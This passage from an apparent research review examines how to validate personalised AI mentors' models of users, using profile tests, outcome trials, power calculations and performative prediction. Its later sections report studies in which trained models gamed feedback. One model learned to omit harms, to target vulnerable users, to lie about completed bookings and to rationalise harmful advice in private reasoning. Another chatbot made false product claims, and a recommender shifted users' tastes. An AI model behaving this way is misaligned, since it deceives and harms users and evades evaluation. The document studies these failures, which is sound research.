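In the first two rows, the last column measures whether the model accepted the user's framing of the problem. In the debates, it measures how open the model was to the user's opinion.

When giving personal advice, models that had a description of the user were warmer but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. This is encouraging, but the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random, and the judge didn't assess whether the challenges were justified. A model might tell the engineer that her real problem was anxiety just because her description mentioned anxiety. In debates, personalisation made the models concede more, especially to users whose descriptions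 suggested that they wanted validation.

Kelley and Riedl also created GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a user's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. For instance, someone may want to avoid injury but prefer extreme workouts. In one test, a model had to defend the long-term goal through ten rounds of objections from a simulated user, and it increasingly gave way. Giving the model a description of the user made no significant difference, but it gave way significantly more often when the user supported the objections with invented personal experiences.

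This would be a serious fault in a mentor, though giving way is sometimes correct. If the engineer said that she had once led a team and been miserable for a year, the mentor should take that into account. The benchmark gives the user's long-term goal from the start, but a mentor would often have to infer it. If the inference was wrong, the user's resistance might be the best evidence of the mistake.

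### Corrections to specific claims

Forer concluded that people make more mistakes when they judge a whole description than when they judge its statements separately. Overall ratings of an adviser can be uninformative too. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalising an AI's advice with context about the person changed people's decisions and made them feel more influenced, but detected no effect on their trust in the AI or their ratings of its intelligence or response quality.

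A mentor could instead show the engineer one claim at a time, with the evidence for it. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues tested this with 20 office workers in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026). A language model read 90 days of each person's meeting transcripts and chats and rated their communication style on a standard questionnaire. The participants rated themselves on the same questionnaire, then compared the two sets of ratings alongside excerpts from their conversations.

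Shang and colleagues classified the results of 411 such comparisons:

| Participant's decision | Number |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's rating | 141 |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the AI's | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Changed their own rating to match the AI's | 31 |
| Gave no clear decision | 55 |

Participants moved at least partway towards the AI's position in 73 of the 215 clear disagreements, or about a third. One participant had said they didn't often make people laugh, but after seeing the evidence agreed that they did. A developer who treated the original self-ratings as correct would have counted that disagreement as the AI's mistake.

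But some of the agreement was weak evidence that the model was right. When the AI found no examples of a trait such as anger, it gave the lowest rating by default, and many participants also gave themselves low ratings for anger at work. The AI also tended to rate desirable qualities higher than participants did. Its ratings of how precisely they communicated were an average of 1.7 points higher on a five-point scale. Some participants who raised their own ratings decided that they had been too hard on themselves. The excerpts may have reminded them of real strengths, or the AI may have flattered them into agreement.

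A developer could check for careless agreement by mixing in claims that were written about other people. If the engineer accepted 80% of the claims written about her and 70% of those written about strangers, most of her agreement would not depend on her own profile. The mentor could also test her corrections. If she says she reads the job adverts for her sister, who is a nurse, most of the adverts should be for nursing jobs.

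### Inferring recorded thoughts

The psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed a way to measure how well one person understands another's thoughts without asking the other person whether the guesses are right. In their standard experiment, they filmed two people talking. One of them then watched the recording, stopped it wherever they remembered having had a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. The other watched the same recording and guessed what their partner had been thinking at each stop. Independent judges scored each guess 0 if it differed from the recorded thought, 1 if it was similar and 2 if it was essentially the same. Strangers typically scored around a fifth of the possible points, and close friends around a third.

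A mentor could take the same test. The engineer would replay part of an evening on her computer and record her thoughts before seeing the mentor's guesses. With ten thoughts, the maximum would be 20 points, so a mentor that earned 7 would score 35%. The judges should also compare each guess with a thought from a different moment. If those mismatched pairs scored 20%, much of the mentor's score would come from guesses that suited almost any moment, such as "she is tired".

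This method has her report what she remembers thinking without explaining it, which avoids some of the errors Nisbett and Wilson described. Because she writes her thoughts down first, the mentor can't talk her into agreeing with its guess. She might still forget a thought or leave out an embarrassing one. A passing thought also isn't the same as a lasting hope. She might think "I should apply for this" one evening and have no wish to leave by the next morning.

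### Picking one's own profile

Another test is to give the engineer five profiles without names, one about her and four about other people, and ask her to choose the one that fits her best. If the profiles were as general as Forer's sketch, she could only guess, and would have a one-in-five chance of being right.

She would need to choose many times, with different profiles each time so that she couldn't remember her answer. The mentor could write 30 short profiles of her on separate subjects, such as how she responds to criticism and what she wants from a job. If she guessed every time, she would get 30 × 0.2 = 6 right on average, and she would get 12 or more right only about 1% of the time. Ten correct answers would be much less convincing, because she would get ten or more by luck about 6% of the time.

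Twelve correct answers would be strong evidence that the profiles contained something specific to her, but the profiles could still be mostly wrong. If she recognised a quarter of the 30 and guessed the rest, she would get 7.5 + 22.5/5 = 12 right on average. The calculation also assumes that her choices are independent. If one distinctive fact appeared in all 30 profiles, she might use it to identify many of them.

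The other four profiles must describe people similar to her. If hers were the only one that mentioned engineering, she could identify it even if its description of her character was entirely wrong. Developers would also have to remove obvious facts and her own turns of phrase, and make the profiles about equally flattering. They could also have 30 users choose once each, but this would test the mentor's general method and reveal little about the engineer's profile.

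Psychologists have tried a simpler version in which people chose between a true profile and a false one. People identified their own results from a personality questionnaire more often than chance, but couldn't identify their own astrological profiles. When they only rated the profiles for accuracy, the effect that Forer had found raised the scores of both kinds and obscured this difference.

The psychologist Barry Beyerstein also proposed having people pick out their own profiles, to guard against self-deception. But Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions* notes that his test still relies on the person's own judgement and isn't meant to measure whether a profile is accurate. People can recognise a profile built from their questionnaire answers partly because it repeats what they said about themselves.

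### Needs the person doesn't recognise

Suppose the engineer has always thought she works best alone, but the mentor notices that she seems happier in weeks when she works closely with other people, and infers that she needs more company. She might reject that claim, and fail to recognise herself in a profile that included it. Testing whether the model can infer her recorded thoughts wouldn't help either, because she can't have recorded a thought about a need that has never occurred to her. Railton's dehydrated traveller, who longed for milk, would also have rejected a profile saying that he needed clear liquids.

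If the mentor is right that she needs company, each of these tests would either count its insight as an error or miss it. If it repeated her belief that she works best alone, it could pass them all and still be wrong. The mentor could show her the evidence and ask her to reconsider, but she might then agree only because the argument was persuasive. To find out whether she needs more company, someone would have to compare how she does over several months with more of it and with less.

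## Can later well-being or progress towards goals serve as the training signal?

A comparison over several months could show that the engineer needs more company even if she never agrees. Judging advice in general by its outcomes is attractive because it doesn't depend on the user's agreement either. People want a mentor to make their lives better, and a system rewarded for how the engineer's life is going in two years would gain nothing by flattering her today. Anderson and colleagues therefore want developers to train a well-being mode on longer-term results, such as less regret and steady progress towards goals.

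Progress towards a goal is easier to record than well-being, but the goal may be a mistake. If the engineer told her mentor that she wanted to run a department within two years, and she succeeded, a mentor scored on progress would get the highest score even if she hated the work. A well-being questionnaire would detect that, but whoever writes the questions has to choose between rival accounts of a good life.

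### What a good result would show

Suppose she takes the management post in October on the mentor's advice and says two years later that she is content. By then she may have exchanged thousands of messages with the mentor, and training would have to identify which of them contributed to her contentment. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. They point out that as the delay grows, training drifts towards more plentiful signals, such as engagement. The company may also have replaced the underlying model by then, so the result would apply to a mentor no longer in use.

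Her contentment would also depend on her health, her new boss, how many orders the firm had and how well she slept the night before the questionnaire. And nobody could know how content she would have been had she declined. If her satisfaction rose from 6 out of 10 to 7, the advice may have helped, or she might have reached 8 without it, in which case the advice left her less satisfied.

Advice can help even when the user model behind it is wrong, as with the earlier suggestion that she try the post for three months. The mentor might have believed that she wanted to lead, when she is content only because the post is safe from the redundancies she feared. Advice can also turn out badly when the mentor is right about her hopes, for example if the firm loses its largest contract and closes her department.

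One result is only weak evidence of whether the mentor was right. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is a 50% chance the mentor is right about her hope to lead. If it is right, she has a 70% chance of being content after two years in the post. If it is wrong, she has a 50% chance, because people often adapt to jobs they didn't want. If she is then content, the probability that the mentor was right rises from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. If she is unhappy, it falls to 38%.

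The mentor could learn more from a more specific prediction by writing down an outcome condition, an observable event, fixed in advance, that would count for or against the user model. For example, if she reads job adverts because she fears redundancy, she should mostly stop once her job is safe, but if she longs to leave the firm, she should carry on. Suppose the probability of her stopping is 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.2 under the second. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand and she stops, the first becomes 80% likely, whether or not she likes the new job.

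### How many observations it would take

Nobody can live the same two years both with and without the advice, so researchers choose at random who gets it and compare the groups' average results. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance. Researchers measure the effect in standard deviations, which show how large it is relative to the ordinary variation in results. The smaller the effect, the more people they need.

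With n observations in each condition, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need d to be about 2.8 times that figure. This gives

**n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²**

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore requires about 1,570 observations per condition. A company with 3,140 willing users could collect them all at once. One person who alternated between two kinds of advice, and gave one independent observation a week, would need about 60 years.

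| Effect (standard deviations) | Observations per condition | Time for one person, weekly | Time for one person, daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 60 years | 8.6 years |
| 0.3 | 174 | 6.7 years | About a year |
| 0.5 | 63 | 2.4 years | 4 months |
| 0.8 | 25 | 11 months | 7 weeks |

For one person, the standard deviation measures how much her own results vary from week to week or day to day. The daily figures are optimistic because one day tends to resemble the next. Suppose she spent long periods on each kind of advice, and the correlation in her mood was 0.5 between consecutive days and halved with each additional day. Three days of data would then give about as much information as one independent day, so detecting an effect of 0.3 would take three years instead of one.

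So a mentor can't learn from one user's life which of its habits improve that life slightly. It could learn from thousands of users which advice tends to work for people with similar records, but that would be weak evidence of whether it was right about the engineer.

### Does personal information improve the results?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial large enough to look for small effects. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight of the nine conditions, they discussed their health, career or relationships. In the ninth, they discussed their hobbies. The first eight conditions combined three variations in what the model received: more or less emphasis on safety, a request for practical or general advice, and personal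 information (demographic facts, questionnaire answers and answers about the chosen subject) or none. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. In the first group, the figure was 77.7% with personal information and 73.6% without it.

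The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score and measured how it changed:

| Comparison | Difference just after the chat | Difference two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| All personal advice, compared with hobby chat | −0.09 | −0.02, no clear difference |
| Advice with personal information, compared with hobby chat | −0.07 | Less than 0.001, no clear difference |
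| Advice with personal information, compared with advice without it | – | +0.05 |

People whose adviser had personal information about them were slightly better off afterwards than people whose adviser had none, but no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think the information probably offset some of the negative effect of discussing a problem and added no real benefit. Without the hobby group, the trial would have made the personalised adviser look modestly beneficial.

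If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, detecting an effect of 0.05 would normally take about 6,280 people per condition, but this comparison had roughly 1,000. The researchers could detect it partly because they compared each person's score with their score before the chat, which removes lasting differences between people.

The trial also gives developers a reason not to reward a mentor whenever someone follows its advice. People who reported following the advice had larger gains in well-being, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Those who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to act and to feel better. More than 60% of people said they had followed even high-stakes advice. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more, so a system trained to get its advice followed might learn to flatter.

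In a second trial, from Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). One group's chatbot was given no information about them. Another group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third group's received a description that a language model had written from a long survey about each person's life, habits and personality.

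Repeated use affected more outcomes than personalisation did. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became readier to take its advice. Personalisation made no clear difference to closeness, usefulness, regret or people's confidence in their own abilities, although people did notice it. Their ratings of how well the chatbot knew them and tailored its replies were 0.67 standard deviations higher with remembered conversations than with no information, and 0.79 higher with the survey. Users can evidently feel that a system knows them without measurably benefiting from it, at least within a week.

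People whose chatbot was personalised, so that it remembered earlier conversations, did begin to reveal personal facts at a faster rate. After the study, people in the groups with and without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group were not.

Oddly, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice on the first day, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. One group's chatbot had no conversations to remember yet, only instructions to personalise, and these may have put people off. Comparing a personalised system with an ordinary one can therefore pick up effects that don't come from knowing the user.

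Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.3, but analysed about 330. They could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in the UK trial. They also told the chatbots not to speculate beyond the information supplied, so the trial didn't test the kind of inference a mentor would need. They summarise an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which likewise found that an AI's memory of past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health, although it made them see the AI more as a friend.

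### Longer trials and harder outcomes

The most encouraging well-being results come from a trial of Flourish, an app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. Sunnie asks users how they are feeling and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. The students with the app used it on about three and a half days a week.

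By the sixth week, they scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the waiting group on positive feelings. Their sense of belonging and their resilience improved, and their loneliness fell faster. Their mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships, held steady, while both declined in the waiting group. The trial found no effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

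Students on the waiting list got nothing in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from having any new source of support, or from expecting to feel better. No students used Sunnie without personalisation, so the trial can't show whether the app's model of each student contributed anything. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

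Income is harder to raise just by expecting it to rise. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave about half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. Both groups received something meant to help, so they had a similar reason to report good news. The researchers asked about profits and revenue three times before the trial and four times in the two months or so after it began.

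Profit was a very noisy measure. Before the trial, monthly profits averaged 19,550 Kenyan shillings, with a standard deviation of 23,420. To reduce the noise, the researchers combined weekly and monthly profits and revenue into an index, adjusted for each business's earlier performance, and pooled the later surveys. The mentor's estimated effect on this index was only 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.16.

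The entrepreneurs with the business guide show why the study needed a comparison group. Otis and colleagues report in their online appendix that this group's average monthly profit rose from about 20,100 to 25,700 shillings, or 28%, without any AI mentor. An entrepreneur who had the mentor and saw the same rise would naturally have credited it. Training on each user's profits would have rewarded the system for an increase that was happening anyway.

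The average also hid a difference between users. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the mentor, while those who had been doing well may have gained about 15%, though the evidence for the gain was weaker. The working paper suggested that this was because the weaker performers had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, traced the gap to which suggestions people chose to carry out, and found that neither the questions nor the advice seemed to explain it. The appendix illustrates this with a list of ideas in which cutting prices loses money and renting out new gaming accessories makes money.

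The outcome in that trial reflected both the quality of the suggestions and the entrepreneur's choice among them. A good user model might help by predicting, for example, that someone will tend to pick the price cut from every list. The mentor could then leave price cuts out, but the trial didn't test this.

### Randomising the same person many times

Health-app researchers can collect many comparisons from few people by running a micro-randomised trial. Software repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a suggestion, then measures what they do soon afterwards. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) cites a well-known example, HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. For six weeks, it made this random choice up to five times a day for each of 44 adults, or up to 9,240 times in total, and counted the person's steps over the next half hour. Suggestions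 increased step counts by about 14% on average. The increase was 66% at the start but faded over the following weeks.

A mentor could use this method to find out whether a reminder before a difficult meeting helps the engineer stay calm. The method depends on effects that appear quickly and then wear off. It would not work for advice to accept the management post, because the next half hour could not show whether that advice was right.

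Doctors sometimes run a trial on a single patient, who switches between a treatment and a comparison in random order. A trial like this could test whether the engineer needs more company at work. Every Monday a coin toss would decide whether she worked mostly with colleagues or mostly alone, and every Friday she would rate her week. In just under a year she could detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but if she hardly noticed the lack of company, she would have little reason to change her job.

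This trial would test the user model more directly than advice could, because a coin flip would determine what she does, regardless of how much she trusts the mentor. She would know which kind of week she was having, though, and her expectations might influence her ratings. The benefits of company might also build slowly, over months of getting to know people. And many of the most important decisions, such as whether to become a manager, can't be alternated from week to week.

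### Swapping the profile

Even a large trial of a personalised adviser doesn't show whether its profile of the user helped. An adviser with a profile differs from one without in other ways too, including the length of its instructions and the user's impression that it knows her. A profile-swap test removes these differences by giving the same adviser, with the same instructions, either the engineer's own profile or an equally detailed profile of somebody else. Software chooses the profile at random, and she doesn't know which one the adviser has. If people consistently do better with their own profiles, the improvement must come from the information about them in those profiles.

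The other profile should describe someone similar, such as another engineer with a similar offer, as in the test where she picks out her own profile. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) calls this kind of comparison a wrong-user control and points out that another person's history differs in subject matter as well as in preferences. A nurse's profile would make advice to the engineer worse simply because it was about nursing. Developers could also keep the plain facts the same in both profiles and swap only the inferences about hopes, needs and temperament, which would make it harder for her to spot the substitute.

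Researchers have used several versions of this test on predictions and written output. *PRIME* (2025) swapped the profiles of 41 active users of an online forum, and the model weights trained on each user, for those of other users, who ranged from very similar to very different. The predictions got worse on every measure. *Less Is Personal* (2026) adds a control that keeps a person's own records but shuffles what they did in each situation. In the engineer's case, the shuffled records might show her turning down a design project and eagerly taking on a trainee, when she had done the opposite. If an adviser did just as well with the shuffled records, it would be relying on the topics in her profile and ignoring her choices.

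Swapping the engineer's profile doesn't remove everything the adviser can learn about her, because a language model can also infer a good deal from her messages. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) varies the profile and the preceding conversation separately, so that either can match the user, belong to a different kind of user, or be missing. The same design would show how much a mentor's stored user model adds to what the engineer has just said.

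Neither the UK trial nor Google DeepMind's included a swap, so they can't show how much of any benefit depended on having the right person's details. A swap test of life outcomes would need many people if the profile rarely changed the advice. Suppose the profile changes the recommendation for one question in ten, and in those cases the right profile improves the result by 0.5 standard deviations. Averaged over all questions, the effect is 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 6,280 outcomes per condition.

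Developers could avoid most of that work by generating both answers before anyone sees either, then following up only the questions where the two recommendations differ. With an effect of 0.5, they would need 63 outcomes per condition and could expect to find enough such questions among about 1,260.

Half of the people in this test would receive advice meant for someone else, so the test suits small, reversible decisions better than the offer of a management post. A positive result would also apply only to the profile as a whole. The adviser might do better with the engineer's profile because the profile was right about her temperament, even if it was quite wrong about her hopes. Developers would have to swap one claim at a time to check each one, and the effect of a single claim would usually be smaller and harder to detect.

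### Signals that arrive sooner

A developer who can't wait two years could ask people after a few days what had seemed worthwhile, as Forethought suggests in its sketch of a system for recommending things to read and watch. The system would combine these answers with data on what people are naturally drawn to, which items led them on to something better or emptier, and occasional longer interviews. It would then learn to predict the rare, considered judgements from the plentiful everyday data. Combining these sources is meant to stop the system from exploiting the weaknesses of any single measure.

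Forethought concedes that people may be poor judges of what was useful to them, even afterwards. It also says that building a good system may require data about long-term preferences that only a good system could collect. The sources may also all contain the same mistake, such as the engineer's belief that she works best alone.

Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires and questions about the particular decision. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the system, and would train on them only after showing that they were valid. They illustrate why single replies aren't enough with a hypothetical user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each reply that the other person is "probably just busy" may be reasonable, but weeks of them could keep the user from facing the truth.

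They describe three training signals for such cases, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone to tolerate uncertainty. The second is a value model, which predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third compares whole conversations and favours those that people later regret less.

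With a value model, developers can reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. If the predicted chance that the engineer will be content rises from 0.50 to 0.58 after one reply, that reply gets 0.08. If it falls to 0.55 after the next, that reply gets -0.03. The mentor can't build up reward by repeatedly raising and lowering her prospects, because the changes cancel. Once the outcome is known, a final correction adds the difference between it and the last prediction, so the total depends only on the outcome and the starting estimate. In theory, the best strategy is then the same as if developers had waited and rewarded only the outcome. But if they never collect the real outcome, they are training the mentor to raise the value model's predictions, even when those predictions are wrong.

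Some critics object that later well-being and progress towards goals are too noisy and private to train on. Anderson and colleagues agree that these outcomes are hard to measure, but reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which can also affect people's lives and which nobody audits.

Another approach is to simulate the future. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' details. When the training signal was satisfaction at the end of the chat, the chatbot learned to make false claims, such as telling a shopper who needed an 8K television that a model had 8K resolution when it didn't. In the alternative method, another model simulates what the shopper buys and what happens next, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the result. The simulator can work out the result without reading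 the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating how well a purchase will turn out doesn't raise the rating.

Language models played both the shoppers and the evaluators during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
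| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that misled them as for one that served them well. This is strong evidence for waiting to collect ratings until people know the result, at least for choices like these. The shoppers had fixed requirements, and a simulator could easily check whether a product met them. But a simulator would need a user model to simulate the engineer's next two years, because it would have to predict how she would feel about managing people. If it used the mentor's own mistaken model of her, the simulated engineer would be delighted with the post and training would reinforce the mistake. Errors in the simulator can therefore still lead to wrong advice, even though Liang and colleagues are right that they give the chatbot no reason to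 flatter anyone.

Language models may also be unable to stand in for a user's later judgement. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which personalised features of an AI research tool its users had liked or disliked. The models had examples and the same background material as the users. None did better than always giving the more common answer.

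Human experts can also judge a plan before its results are known. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), lifestyle coaches compared pairs of plans for 49 cases without knowing how each was made. The same language model wrote both plans from the person's records, but for one it also had a simulation of how that person's health might change. The coaches preferred that plan 71.4% of the time, and 71.0% of the time they thought people would be more likely to stick to it. This suggests that the simulation made the plans more convincing to professionals, but the comparison didn't measure whether anyone stuck to them.

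Outcomes make a better signal when they come quickly and researchers can observe them directly. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that personal feedback from an AI coach improved how people responded to others' troubles, and that it helped more than an instructional video on four of six measures. A similar exercise might prepare the engineer for difficult conversations with her staff. It would show whether she had learned the skill, but not whether she wanted a job full of such conversations.

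### Outcomes as an alarm

Psychotherapists have used outcomes more modestly for over twenty years. In routine outcome monitoring, patients regularly fill in a questionnaire, often at every session, and the therapist sees how the scores change. More advanced systems compare each patient's progress with what would be expected from earlier patients' data, and warn the therapist when it is much worse.

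Therapists seem to need the warning. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians predicted which of their 550 patients would get worse. They named three, but 40 got worse. An AI mentor might similarly overestimate how well people would do after taking its advice.

The most comprehensive analysis, of 58 studies, found that monitoring reduced symptoms slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 700 patients per condition, and de Jong and colleagues think many of the trials were too small. The protocol for a new trial, *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, makes the same criticism. In most studies, the therapist saw the same questionnaire that researchers used to judge success, so patients who had learned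 to pay attention to it may have answered differently.

Some recent studies found no benefit from warnings alone, and suggest that they can be demoralising when nobody explains what to do next. Systems tend to work better when they also include questions about the therapy, such as how motivated the patient is and how well patient and therapist work together.

A mentor could use the engineer's well-being in this way without using it to grade its advice. Suppose most new managers are less satisfied for three months and then recover. If her satisfaction were still falling in the fifth month, the mentor couldn't tell from her scores whether it had misjudged her, given her bad advice or sent her to a struggling firm. But it would have good reason to ask her what was going wrong and to check its beliefs about her before advising her again.

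## What if the mentor changes the person it is modelling?

Suppose the mentor decides that the engineer isn't a leader and tells her so. She was undecided, the remark stays with her, and she turns down the management post. A year later she writes in a questionnaire that she dislikes taking charge, agrees with the mentor's description of her, and says she is content designing products. The mentor predicted all of this, perhaps because it understood her from the start, or perhaps because its remark led her to fit the description.

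Influence can therefore make a wrong user model pass every check discussed so far. It can also make a correct one fail, for instance if she takes the post to prove the mentor wrong. The risk is probably greatest for people who don't know what they want, which is often when people ask for advice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more once they have chosen it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand.

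### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training assumes that outcomes come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the forecasts of a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on the outcomes it helps to bring about:

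**PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over outcomes Z from D(θ)**

Here ℓ measures the forecast's error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it causes would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, when each model is judged on the outcomes it would cause.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to the engineer. Suppose she has a 60% chance of accepting the post if the mentor tells her that the chances are even, and every 10 points it adds to its forecast raise her actual chance by 3 points. A forecast of 64.3% is then stable, because it matches her actual chance. But a forecast of 75% gets a slightly better (lower) Brier score, 0.225 compared with 0.230, even though her actual chance would be only 67.5%. The exaggeration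 makes her decision easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it. The logarithmic and Brier scores reward honest forecasts only when the forecast can't affect the result.

If people react only weakly to forecasts and the error measure is well behaved, repeated retraining leads to a stable model, which Perdomo and colleagues proved is close to the optimal one. That guarantee can be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. They compare such a model to someone in an online echo chamber, who hears their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether they make sense anywhere else. Even the optimal model only minimizes errors, and the engineer might be better off with a mentor that predicted her less accurately.

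### How a wrong belief confirms itself

An invented case shows how a mentor could become certain of something false. The engineer hopes to lead but has never said so, and her firm occasionally asks her to run a small project. Her chance of agreeing depends on what the mentor tells her:

| What the mentor says | Chance of agreeing if she hopes to lead | Chance of agreeing if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
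| Nothing | 80% | 20% |
| She isn't a leader | 10% | 5% |
| She would make a fine leader | 95% | 90% |

The mentor starts with a 30% probability that she hopes to lead, so it discourages her, and she declines. If it interprets her refusal using the first row, as though it had said nothing, it will treat the refusal as four times as likely from someone without that hope. Its probability falls to 10%, and after a second discouraged refusal to 3%. A mentor that started at 70% would encourage her, see her agree, and raise its probability to 97% after two projects. With that encouragement, she would probably have agreed even if she had no wish to lead, so the mentor would be right mostly by luck.

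The discouraging mentor would also do well on predictions. Once it has learned that she agrees only 10% of the time, its expected logarithmic score is 0.325, where lower is better. A mentor that said nothing and correctly predicted an 80% chance would score 0.500. More testing of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape the data and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

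If the first mentor used the second row instead, one refusal would lower its probability only from 30% to 29%. But it would have to know how strongly its remarks affect her, which it can't learn by giving her the same advice every time.

A digital twin has a similar problem. Gwern suggests tuning the prototype to predict a set of Gwern's recent comments that it hasn't seen. If Gwern wrote those comments after months of working with the model, the predictions could improve because Gwern had become more like the model, rather than the reverse.

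### Evidence that training can reward influence

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a system that chooses what to show people online. The simulated users' tastes gradually moved towards what they expected the system to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably and were therefore easier to satisfy, so the system could do better by shifting users towards those tastes. One version of the system learned to maximise engagement at the next step, and another over the long term.

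The researchers then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those the users had when they chose, those they had at the start, and those they would have developed if the system had recommended items at random.

| System | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
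| Long-term, trained on all three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. The third system's high scores are partly to be expected, since it was rewarded for them, but it got about 30% less engagement than the long-term system. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and it doesn't show how often real recommenders have the same opportunity.

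Language models can learn more selective behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users and was then trained to make the behaviour they rated well more likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations, in which users wanted emotional support, a travel booking, advice on a risky choice or an opinion on politics.

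Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings afterwards. A mentor rewarded for how the engineer felt a week after her decision would have a similar incentive.

In the emotional-support conversations, the researchers also varied how many users would reward encouragement of harmful habits. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from the descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. If the model misbehaved with all of these users and nobody else, a random check of 100 conversations would still have a 13% chance of missing the behaviour entirely. Training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy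 and toxicity.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the researchers let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. So a mentor's stated concern for the engineer would be poor evidence that its influence was good for her.

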